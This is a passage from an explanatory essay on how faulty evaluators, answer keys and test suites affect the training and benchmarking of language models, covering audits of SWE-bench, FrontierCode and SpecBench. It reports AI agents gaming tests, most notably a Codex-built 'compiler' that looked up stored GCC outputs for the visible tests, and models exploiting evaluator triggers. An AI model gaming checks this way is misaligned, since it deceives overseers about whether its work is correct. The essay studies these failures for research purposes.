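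Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts are right, and the evaluator rewards 70% of right attempts and 20% of wrong ones. It then rewards 70 right attempts and 180 wrong ones, so a search that picks at random from the rewarded attempts would succeed only 28% of the time, which is its precision ceiling. Training can do better because it averages over many attempts, and a right attempt is still more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one. If the model goes from being right 10% of the time to being right every time, its expected reward rises from 0.25 to 0.7.

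Dividing by the standard deviation, as in the third step above, changes the size of the signal but not its direction. Rad and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of training, accuracy climbs towards 100% when $t$ is larger than $f$ and falls towards zero when $t$ is smaller. The amount of noise affects only how fast accuracy changes. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicts.

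Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much noise in test results an 8-billion-parameter model could tolerate while learning from 374 short Python exercises. Each group of attempts had a fixed probability of having all its test results reversed. Without noise, the trained model passed 89% of the tests on 90 other exercises. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered this score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by two. At 40%, the score dropped substantially.

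These results roughly fit the formula. Reversing 20% of the groups gives $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$, which leaves 60% of the signal, while reversing 40% leaves only 20%. Longer training might have recovered some of the loss at 40%. The small losses at 20% are also uncertain, since the true loss could be almost three points.

### Errors that a model can learn

Real evaluators rarely make mistakes at random. A test suite that never tries a leap year will pass the same faulty date function every time. The false-acceptance rate then depends on what the model writes, and training can change it. For small changes in $p$ and $f$, the expected reward changes by

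$$(t-f)\,\Delta p + (1-p)\,\Delta f.$$

The first term is the benefit of being right more often, and the second is the benefit of getting more wrong answers accepted. On a hard task, $p$ is close to zero, so the second benefit is largest. As $f$ rises, the first benefit shrinks, reaching zero when the evaluator accepts wrong answers as often as right ones.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built specific mistakes into an evaluator for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both got about 20% of answers right before training and about 90% after training with a perfect evaluator.

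| Mistake in the evaluator | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower, but accuracy still rose |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Accuracy levelled off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levelled off too low |
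| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy fell to nearly zero |

Consistent false rejections did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the evaluator rejected English, the smaller model answered in Chinese, and the larger one added repetitive words that caused language-detection errors. False rejections can still block learning if the model cannot avoid them, for example if an evaluator rejects every answer on some topic.

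Consistent false acceptances were worse. When near misses counted as right, the evaluator accepted almost every wrong answer by about training step 50, so the reward provided little signal for further improvement.

The two trigger words had different effects because a model that began with "Certainly" then did the sum properly, while one that used "python" wrote code and invented its output, giving −33.054 for the sum above instead of 79.637. In the "python" case, training therefore reinforced a habit that led to wrong answers. In further tests with three-word phrases, those that usually came with wrong answers tended to cause a collapse if they were common, but mostly died out before doing any harm if they were rare.

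The evaluator's error rate at the start of training didn't predict how accurate the trained models would be. In one test, Egashira and colleagues made the evaluator accept near misses only on one side of the right answer. This reduced the number of wrong answers it accepted at first, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because the one-sided reward pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low. They also cite a 2025 comparison of mathematics checkers by Huang and colleagues, in which model judges were more accurate than fixed rules on a set of existing answers but easier to exploit in training. Accuracy on existing answers is therefore not enough to choose an evaluator for training.

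Where accuracy would otherwise have levelled off, using the perfect evaluator on one training step in ten removed most of the damage. Preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. These results are encouraging for tasks whose only good evaluator is expensive, such as a clinical trial, but even one step in ten would have meant 12,800 checks in these experiments (50 steps of 256 attempts each).

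### Wrong answer keys

In 2025 Shao and colleagues reported that a Qwen mathematics model improved substantially even when its rewards were random or its answer key was wrong. These results seem to contradict all of the above. A random reward is as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one, so $t-f$ is zero and the model should learn nothing.

Later work gives reasons to doubt that the model had become better at mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such results to contaminated data, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internal workings and argues that the meaningless rewards switched it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

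Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of the answers in the wrong answer key were actually right, often because the problem had several valid answers or the checker didn't recognise a different way of writing the same one. They removed these and retrained the model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 competition problems was 9% lower than with a correct key, and no better than with a reward just for putting its answer in a box.

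Fewer wrong answers in the key did less harm. When 10% of the answers were wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5%, similar to what Plesner and colleagues found for random noise. When half were wrong, accuracy fell by more than 3%, and none of five improved training methods made up the loss. Errors in a key don't cancel out as random ones do, because every attempt at a problem is graded against the same wrong answer. The evaluator therefore always rejects the right answer and rewards one particular wrong one.

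Zhu and Kang also studied accidental human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from a widely used collection that pairs questions about databases with queries written by people, and found that 372 needed correcting. Models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. Someone has to do the task to write its answer key, so a task that people often get wrong tends to have a faulty key. Each example needed one person to correct it, another to check the correction, and a third if the two disagreed.

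### From mathematics to conversation

Skills learned on one checkable task often carry over to another. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training a 3-billion-parameter model only on algorithm puzzles raised its scores by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 29.7% to 40.6% on a programming test and from 10.7% to 65.4% on a planning test. Its average on four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation, rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. When they trained the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same problems, that average fell to 29.0% or lower. Reinforcement learning changed the model's internal workings less than imitation did, which may be why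 the model lost fewer of its other abilities.

However, all of these tests have right answers that a computer can check. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found that models trained for mathematics did badly at conversation and creative writing. Models they trained with a reward model scored 10–25 points higher on average. The mathematics models came from other groups and differed from theirs in many ways, so the evaluator may explain only part of the gap.

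Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) made the best-controlled comparison, in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of one 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. The last two columns of the table below show how often a model judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of a reference model in two tests of open-ended conversation.

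| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics with an answer key improved the model's conversation a lot. But the model started from a very low level, and part of the gain may come from learning to give a complete answer to a request. Conversation training with a reward model raised its scores much higher. Training on more checkable questions didn't close the gap. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3% and 65.0% on the two conversation tests.

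Skills carried over better from conversation to mathematics and code. The model trained on conversation was trained without an answer key, but nearly matched the mathematics-trained model in both areas. It did somewhat worse on the hardest competition problems (11.7% solved, compared with 14.3%) and on MBPP, a second programming test (56.4%, compared with 61.1%). Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model has already learned something about correctness. Like an answer key, such a model depends on earlier human work, since people first had to compare a large number of answers.

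Both the reward and the conversation scores came from models, which may share biases that people don't have. A second judge gave much lower scores but ranked the models in the same order, and controlling for length and formatting didn't remove the gap between them. A more serious limitation is that every test involved a single reply, so these experiments don't show whether practice on checkable problems makes a model better at a long project such as designing a clinic's appointment system, where the quality of the result may not be clear for months.

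### Rubrics

When a task has no answer key, people can write a rubric, which breaks a vague goal into items that a model judge can grade one at a time. The reward is the weighted share of items that an answer satisfies:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer satisfies item $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the item's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary automatic check is the special case of a rubric with one item, "the answer is correct".

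Suppose a clinic wants a letter telling patients about new booking rules. The rubric might give five points for stating when the rules start, five for explaining how to get an urgent appointment and two for avoiding jargon. A letter that leaves out urgent appointments scores 7 out of 12, or 0.58. Because the score is graded, training can begin before the model has written a good letter.

Rubrics can also improve training on tasks that do have an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes rubrics that penalise mathematical solutions for faulty steps that a check of the final answer would miss. It also reports that combining automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than either alone.

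Someone still has to choose the items, and a letter could satisfy all three of the clinic's items and still confuse patients. The judge also has to grade each item correctly. Plesner and colleagues tested this with something close to a rubric, in which a model judge read each program and predicted whether it would pass each of three tests. Unlike most rubric items, these had exact answers. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model passed 87% of the tests at its best, compared with 90% when the tests were actually run during training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it reached 70% and then fell to 65%, while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of right results, but the smaller one accepted too many wrong ones.

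The gaps in a fixed rubric stay the same throughout training, so a model can find them. In *New Frontier of AI*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Scale AI reported that rubrics that change during training outperformed fixed ones written by people. The system compares the model's latest answers and adds rubric items that separate the better ones from the worse. The company also reported less reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what people wanted, at the stage when the model's scores were already high. The method still needs an evaluator that can tell which of two good-looking answers is better.

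## Why is it hard to write tests that say what software should do?

The test suites that score programs in search and training compare each program's results with the correct ones, so whoever writes a test has to know the correct result. Software engineers call the difficulty of determining it the *test oracle problem*. An oracle is any procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect.

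### Knowing the right output

The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described an extreme case in 1982, in which people write a program because they don't know the answer it is meant to find. One example is a program that looks for the clinic timetable with the shortest waits. As with the round trip through Sweden, a tester can easily confirm that the answer is valid, but not that it is the best.

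The difficulty also affects much more ordinary software. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Over nearly four decades, researchers had made a lot of progress on tools that generate test inputs automatically, but these tools did not supply the expected outputs. Such a tool could run a date-sorting function on a million lists and record every crash, since a crash is almost always a fault, but somebody has to know the right order to catch a list that was sorted incorrectly.

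An oracle can fall short in two ways. Let $G$ be a perfect oracle and $D$ the one that a tester actually has. Barr and colleagues call $D$ sound if, for every behaviour $a$ of the program,

$$D(a) \Rightarrow G(a),$$

and complete if

$$G(a) \Rightarrow D(a).$$

A sound oracle makes no false acceptances, and a complete one makes no false rejections. An oracle can be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. Barr and colleagues write in their survey that in general no oracle can be both, and that nobody knows the ground truth $G$ except in the most trivial cases. A team therefore can't simply calculate how often its tests are wrong, and has to ask people who know what the software is for. At the time of the survey, people were already checking the outputs by hand in most industrial testing.

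### Requirements that turn up late

Suppose an office asks for a date-sorting function and supplies a few examples. The examples may not show whether 03/04/2025 is in March or April, where to put an entry marked "unknown", or whether to keep the dates' original formats or convert them to a common one. The office may never have considered these questions, because they don't come up until a file contains such entries. Someone who writes the tests first has to guess the answers or leave those cases untested. Tests based on a wrong guess will reject correct functions, and leaving a case untested lets incorrect functions pass.

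Requirements also change. Barr and colleagues write that specifications "rapidly fall out of date when they exist at all". After a bug fix, a team can still use the old version of the program as an oracle for everything except the bug. After adding a feature, it can keep the old tests and write some more. But if the requirements change, some of the old tests become wrong. Suppose a clinic used to let patients book up to three days ahead and now lets them book up to a month ahead. Every correct version of the system will now fail an old test that checks that it refuses bookings a week ahead.

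Tests are easier to write once a program exists, because the programmer has had to settle many of these questions. But the tests may then reject other programs whose programmers settled them differently.

### Tests taken from one solution

Coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing models, provide the best measurements of how often this goes wrong, because specialists prepared the evaluators and other specialists later audited them. SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws its problems from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a user had reported a bug or asked for a feature, a programmer had submitted a change, and a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project, had merged it into the official code.

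The benchmark gives a model the user's report and the code as it was before the human change. It then grades the model's change with tests the model never sees. Some came with the human change, and the others are older tests that check that nothing else has broken.

Using these tests as evaluators takes little work, since the projects had already written them. But the programmers wrote the tests to check particular changes, and they knew how those changes worked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples of the problems this can cause. In the first, users of pylint, a tool for checking Python code, wanted its diagrams to show the types that programmers had declared for their data. The programmer who added this put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. The report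 requesting the feature doesn't mention the function, so a model can make the diagrams correct and still fail because its code has no function with that name.

The second example comes from SymPy, a mathematics library, where a single change fixed three bugs in one function. The benchmark's description covers only one of the bugs, but its tests check for all three, so a model that fixes only the described bug will fail.

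### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI had already tried to remove such problems. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three reviewers for each, and published SWE-bench Verified, the 500 problems that passed. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by the research group Epoch AI, 93 developers took part, and the group had estimated that 5–10% of the 500 problems contained errors.

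In February 2026 OpenAI reported a much closer review of 138 of the 500 problems, the ones that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems, or 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular details of the code, like the name `get_annotation`, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. Even if the 362 problems that OpenAI didn't audit were all sound, 16% of the full 500 would be faulty.

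Tests like these can also reward memory, because a model that has seen the original change is more likely to guess its arbitrary details, and so to pass tests that reject other correct changes. For one problem, from the website framework Django, the tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting of that name in about version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the benchmark's problems or solutions in detail.

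OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks were described more carefully. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, experts wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task, sometimes specified the interface, and checked that the tests were relevant and gave consistent results. The pass rate of leading models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

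Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of these tasks were broken too. An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious ones. AI agents then investigated each of these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task, and this review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The faults were mainly of four kinds:

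| Fault | What happens | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand details of the code that the description doesn't mention | False rejection |
| Underspecified description | The tests check requirements that nobody could reasonably infer | False rejection |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested feature | False acceptance |
| Misleading description | The description points to behaviour that the tests reject | False rejection |

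The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two.

The true share may be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed. Low-coverage tests are probably the easiest fault to miss, since there is no failure to investigate when a wrong change passes. Low coverage was the engineers' most common diagnosis for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

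If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% is also hard to interpret. Even a model that solved every sound task would need about 10 percentage points from broken ones to reach that score. Those points could come from correct changes, lucky guesses, incomplete changes that the tests accept or copied answers. In mid-June, before OpenAI's second audit came out, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

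OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody should publish a ranking without an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements the tests assume and a second score on any cleaner subset of problems. Listing the hidden requirements would show readers how much of a score depends on them, but it would require much of the same work as the original audit, since someone has to compare every test with the description of its problem.

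### What maintainers would merge

Both audits mostly found tests that reject good work. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) looked for tests that accept bad work. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review 296 changes written by AI models. For the main comparison, it used changes that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted every change that had failed as rejected. It didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from a model.

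The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% got an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests.

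Some of the rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. These are false acceptances only if the task is to produce a change that the project can keep. Others passed every test but broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to fix the reported problem, so they are false acceptances by any standard.

The 68% figure is a problem for using maintainers as the perfect oracle $G$, because they rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. On average, they rated the same changes 90% of the way to being ready, so many of the rejections probably concerned finishing touches that reviewers disagree about. The figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 changes. METR did not include this uncertainty in its margins of error. The data are compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap at about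 16 to 30 points.

The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so the larger gap could reflect either the project's stricter standards or that reviewer's.

The study has other limits, which could bias the result in either direction. The maintainers couldn't run the automatic checks they normally rely on, and some of the tasks were several years old. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which made it easier for the models' changes to pass. But each model had a single attempt with no feedback, while a human contributor normally revises a change after a review. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with their changes.

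### One faulty test in 27, or three in five?

METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. To check this, METR showed maintainers 31 such changes covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a good change on only one of the problems (3.7%). OpenAI had found faults in 59.4% of the problems it audited, and most of those faults would cause the tests to reject good changes.

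Most of the difference probably comes from how each sample was chosen. OpenAI started with problems that a strong model kept failing. Tests that reject correct changes make models fail, so a sample chosen this way will contain a larger share of faulty tests. METR's 31 changes came from a pilot and a later check. They weren't a random sample either, but METR hadn't picked them from the problems that a strong model failed most often.

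Faulty tests account for a larger share of a model's failures as the model improves. Suppose 82 of 500 problems have tests that reject every solution, and the other 418 have sound tests. A model that gets 40% of the sound problems wrong fails 167 of them plus the 82 faulty ones, so faulty tests cause a third of its failures. A better model that gets only 5% of the sound problems wrong fails 21 of them plus the same 82, so faulty tests cause 80% of its failures. An unchanged evaluator can therefore seem adequate for years and then become the main source of error once the generator is good enough.

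METR and OpenAI also asked different questions. OpenAI's engineers looked for faults in a problem's tests or description that could make a correct change fail, while METR's maintainers judged particular changes. If a model's change was wrong, a maintainer would reject it and METR would record no error, even if the tests were unfair. With only 27 problems, one error would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 19%, even in a random sample.

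METR thought its assumption reasonable partly because developers had screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject valid fixes. OpenAI's audit, published about two weeks earlier, had shown that this screening missed many such tests. If METR's sample included such tests, the maintainers would have accepted somewhat more of the models' work than METR estimated, and the real gap would be smaller.

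### Grading changes as a maintainer would

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, tries to turn the maintainer's decision into an evaluator that runs automatically. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, along with the criteria for grading each one. Some criteria are blockers, meaning faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the change. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise the criteria work as a weighted rubric. The grading combines several methods:

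- Ordinary tests check that the change works and that the rest of the project still does.
- On complex tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to the names and wording in the submitted code, so that a correct change doesn't fail for lacking a function called `get_annotation`.
- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they have to fail. A test that passes both before and after a bug fix hasn't detected the bug.
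- Limits on files and line counts catch changes that touch more than they need to.
- A model judge assesses qualities such as readability and fit with the project's conventions.

One task shows why ordinary tests aren't enough. The task was to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it to print warnings throughout the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text as if every line had gone through the function, so no test of the output can detect the difference. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there, a problem the maintainer made a blocker.

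Each developer spent more than 40 hours on a task. They played a lazy or dishonest programmer and tried to get a bad solution past their own criteria, then wrote an unusual but valid solution to see whether the criteria wrongly rejected it. They also wrote four solutions of varying quality to check that the scores spread out sensibly. Lu and colleagues report a false-acceptance rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

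At 40 hours each, 150 tasks take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. That much work is reasonable for a benchmark, because many models will attempt the same tasks. But a team that wants a search procedure to write one new feature needs an evaluator for that feature. If a programmer could write the feature in a week, spending 40 hours on the evaluator would save no time.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (27 October 2026) has larger tasks, 43% more blockers and more weight on requirements that the instructions don't state. For example, if a description points out a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code, the agent should find and fix both. In OpenAI's audits, a hidden requirement counted as a fault unless a programmer could reasonably infer it. Cognition includes hidden requirements deliberately, and says agents can be expected to infer them from the instructions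 and the existing code. Both companies therefore have to judge what a competent programmer should infer when deciding whether a test is unfair or merely demanding.

The reference solutions also needed work. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, often because reviewers had noticed unusual cases that the merged change handled badly. In one project, an AI agent checking the tasks found a security hole in the merged code. The maintainers had approved that code in the usual way, so even a real decision to merge is an imperfect standard for the benchmark.

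In Cognition's results, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* gives 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. These scores are averages that include partial credit, so they aren't the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge. The stricter criteria and larger tasks also separated models that had looked similar. Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by 10 points on the previous version and by 28 on the new one.

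The grading still depends on the judgement of the people who wrote the criteria, and on language models that adapt tests and assess style. Researchers could check it by repeating METR's study, showing high-scoring changes to other maintainers who haven't seen the criteria and counting how many they would merge. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info".

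## What do coding agents build when a test suite is their only target?

Benchmarks use tests to grade finished programs. A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands over many steps, can also use tests to keep changing a program until it passes. Gaps in the tests then affect what the agent builds. Researchers encountered this problem in automatic bug-repair tools long before language models could program well.

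### Patches that deleted the feature

GenProg is a repair tool that takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, describe how it searches for a patch:

1. Find the code that runs during the failing tests, and change it at random by deleting statements or copying in statements from elsewhere in the program.
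2. Run the tests on each changed version and score it by how many it passes.
3. Pick some versions at random, favouring high scores, and combine and change them to make the next round.
4. Stop when a version passes every test or the time runs out.

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the 414 patches behind this result. Only 110 of them gave the right output on every test, and only 5, which fixed 2 of the bugs, were correct.

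The other 304 patches passed because the test scripts checked too little. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, and did not check the image. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version. A patch could therefore crash the test script, and GenProg counted some of these crashes as passes.

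The remaining wrong patches really did pass the tests, so better scripts would not have caught most of them. Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 only deleted code or made a function or the whole program stop early. This worked because the test that triggers a bug is often the suite's only test of that feature. If the only test of a clinic's waiting list makes the booking system crash, deleting the waiting list fixes the crash and no other test fails. In libtiff, a faulty safety check sometimes rejected valid images. GenProg removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let attackers run their own code.

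Qi and colleagues then built a much simpler tool, Kali, that can only remove functionality. It found patches that passed all the tests for 27 of the bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg, and correct patches for 3, compared with 2. They concluded that a weak test suite may be good enough for programmers, who understand what the software is for, but not for a search guided only by test results.

Inexperienced programmers make similar mistakes. Smith and colleagues collected 998 faulty versions of six short programs that students had written for a course. The students could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not the tests themselves. Smith and colleagues used a second, independent suite to judge repairs by GenProg and by the students. GenProg's repairs often passed the first suite and failed the second, but so did the students', and GenProg did no worse.

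### SpecBench

Language models write much better code than GenProg could, and people now ask them to build whole systems. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured what these models build when they are given tests to pass. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, which takes about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel, which takes about 110,000.

For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a suite of visible tests, each covering a single feature. A held-out suite combines the same features. For a database, the visible tests separately check that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The specification states that people will use the program in this way, and a reference solution passes both suites. Zhao and colleagues then calculate the gap

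$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed. A database that passes every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones has a gap of 65 points.

The experiments used three agents, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, with models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent revised its program repeatedly under one of three search methods. AIDE explores several branches and expands the version with the highest visible score, Linear always revises the latest version, and Autoresearch follows a single sequence of revisions but keeps track of the best version so far.

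Visible scores were close to 100% for every model, but held-out scores varied widely. With Claude Code, the average gap between the two was 43–48 points under all three search methods. The largest gap in any run was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The $R^2$ of this trend was only 0.21, so size is a poor guide to the gap on any one task. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero.

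More search did not reliably reduce the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and with Codex and Claude Code it grew in the later steps. The largest gaps persisted and often grew.

The most extreme case was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler on the same machine, and stored their outputs in a table. Its 2,900-line "compiler" recognised each test program and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. In a clear case of over-optimisation, AIDE chose the table-based version because it scored higher on the visible tests.

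### Does a gap mean that the agent cheated?

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. They argue that the held-out tests add no new requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass both suites, and any gap must come from gaming the visible tests. But a program can also fail the held-out tests because the agent couldn't write a better one.

Zhao and colleagues' inspection of the programs supports this second explanation. Deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the agent had written separate code for each feature, with no shared record of things like column names, so the features failed when a query combined them. Zhao and colleagues write that this is not deliberate reward hacking, although it adds to the gap in the same way.

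The held-out tests are also harder. Suppose each feature of a program works 95% of the time, and a held-out test needs five features to work at once. If the failures are independent, the program will pass 95% of the visible tests but only $0.95^5$, or 77%, of the held-out ones. That is a gap of 18 points without any gaming. Larger programs have more parts that must work together, so honest mistakes could also produce a gap that grows with program size.

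Some gaps come from requirements that the development tests didn't cover. Zhao and colleagues also evaluated a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier written against GCC's "torture" suite of more than 900 test programs. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The torture suite checks that correct programs run correctly, so it never required the compiler to reject a program.

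The results on longer searches are also hard to interpret because the gap between visible and held-out scores can grow while the program improves. If further revisions raise the visible score from 50% to 100% and the held-out score from 45% to 70%, the gap grows from 5 points to 30, even though the program is much better. We can conclude that search made a program worse only if the held-out score falls, as it did when AIDE replaced the real compiler with the table.

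One way to separate gaming from inability is to give an agent the specification but no tests. If its program does just as badly on the held-out suite, the visible tests can't be the cause. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this, because its agents never see the tests or the results. GPT-5.5, the best model tried, passed the core tests, which cover what the specification states or shows, on 66.8% of the stages, but passed all of the new tests on only 28.1%. Agents can therefore do much better on basic tests than on thorough ones even when they have no tests to game.

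Another way, which Zhao and colleagues tried, is to add combined tests to the visible suite and see whether the agent can then pass the held-out ones. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could evidently write that code once they had tests for it. That task has only 11 held-out tests, though, so each one accounts for about 9 points. On several other tasks the gap hardly changed, which suggests that the agents couldn't make the features work together. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points.

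*ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters coding tasks so that a model can pass only by cheating, and reports that stronger models generally cheat more. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found something similar when it compared scores on SWE-Bench Pro under standard and stricter test conditions. The difference was less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6, 14.1 points for the newer Opus 4.8 and 20.7 for Cursor's own Composer 2.5. GPT models generally had smaller differences and did not show the same increase.

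These trends are the opposite of SpecBench's, where stronger models had smaller gaps. The comparison is rough because the models and the opportunities for cheating differ. Still, if cheating caused most of SpecBench's gap, we would expect the gap to grow with ability, as cheating does elsewhere. The gap probably depends mainly on how well a model can build a large program whose parts work together.

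The best evidence about an individual program is usually its code and the record of what the agent did. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a model judge was very good at recognising clear cases of reward hacking, and that adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports that most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data. The gap was much larger in runs that a model judge had labelled as reward hacking, but the judge had seen the held-out scores, which partly explains the difference.

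The reason a database fails on real queries affects what a team should do next, even though the database is equally useless whatever the reason. The team can stop an agent from copying another compiler's output by removing that compiler from the machine, but this won't help an agent that can't design a database.

### Code that gets harder to change

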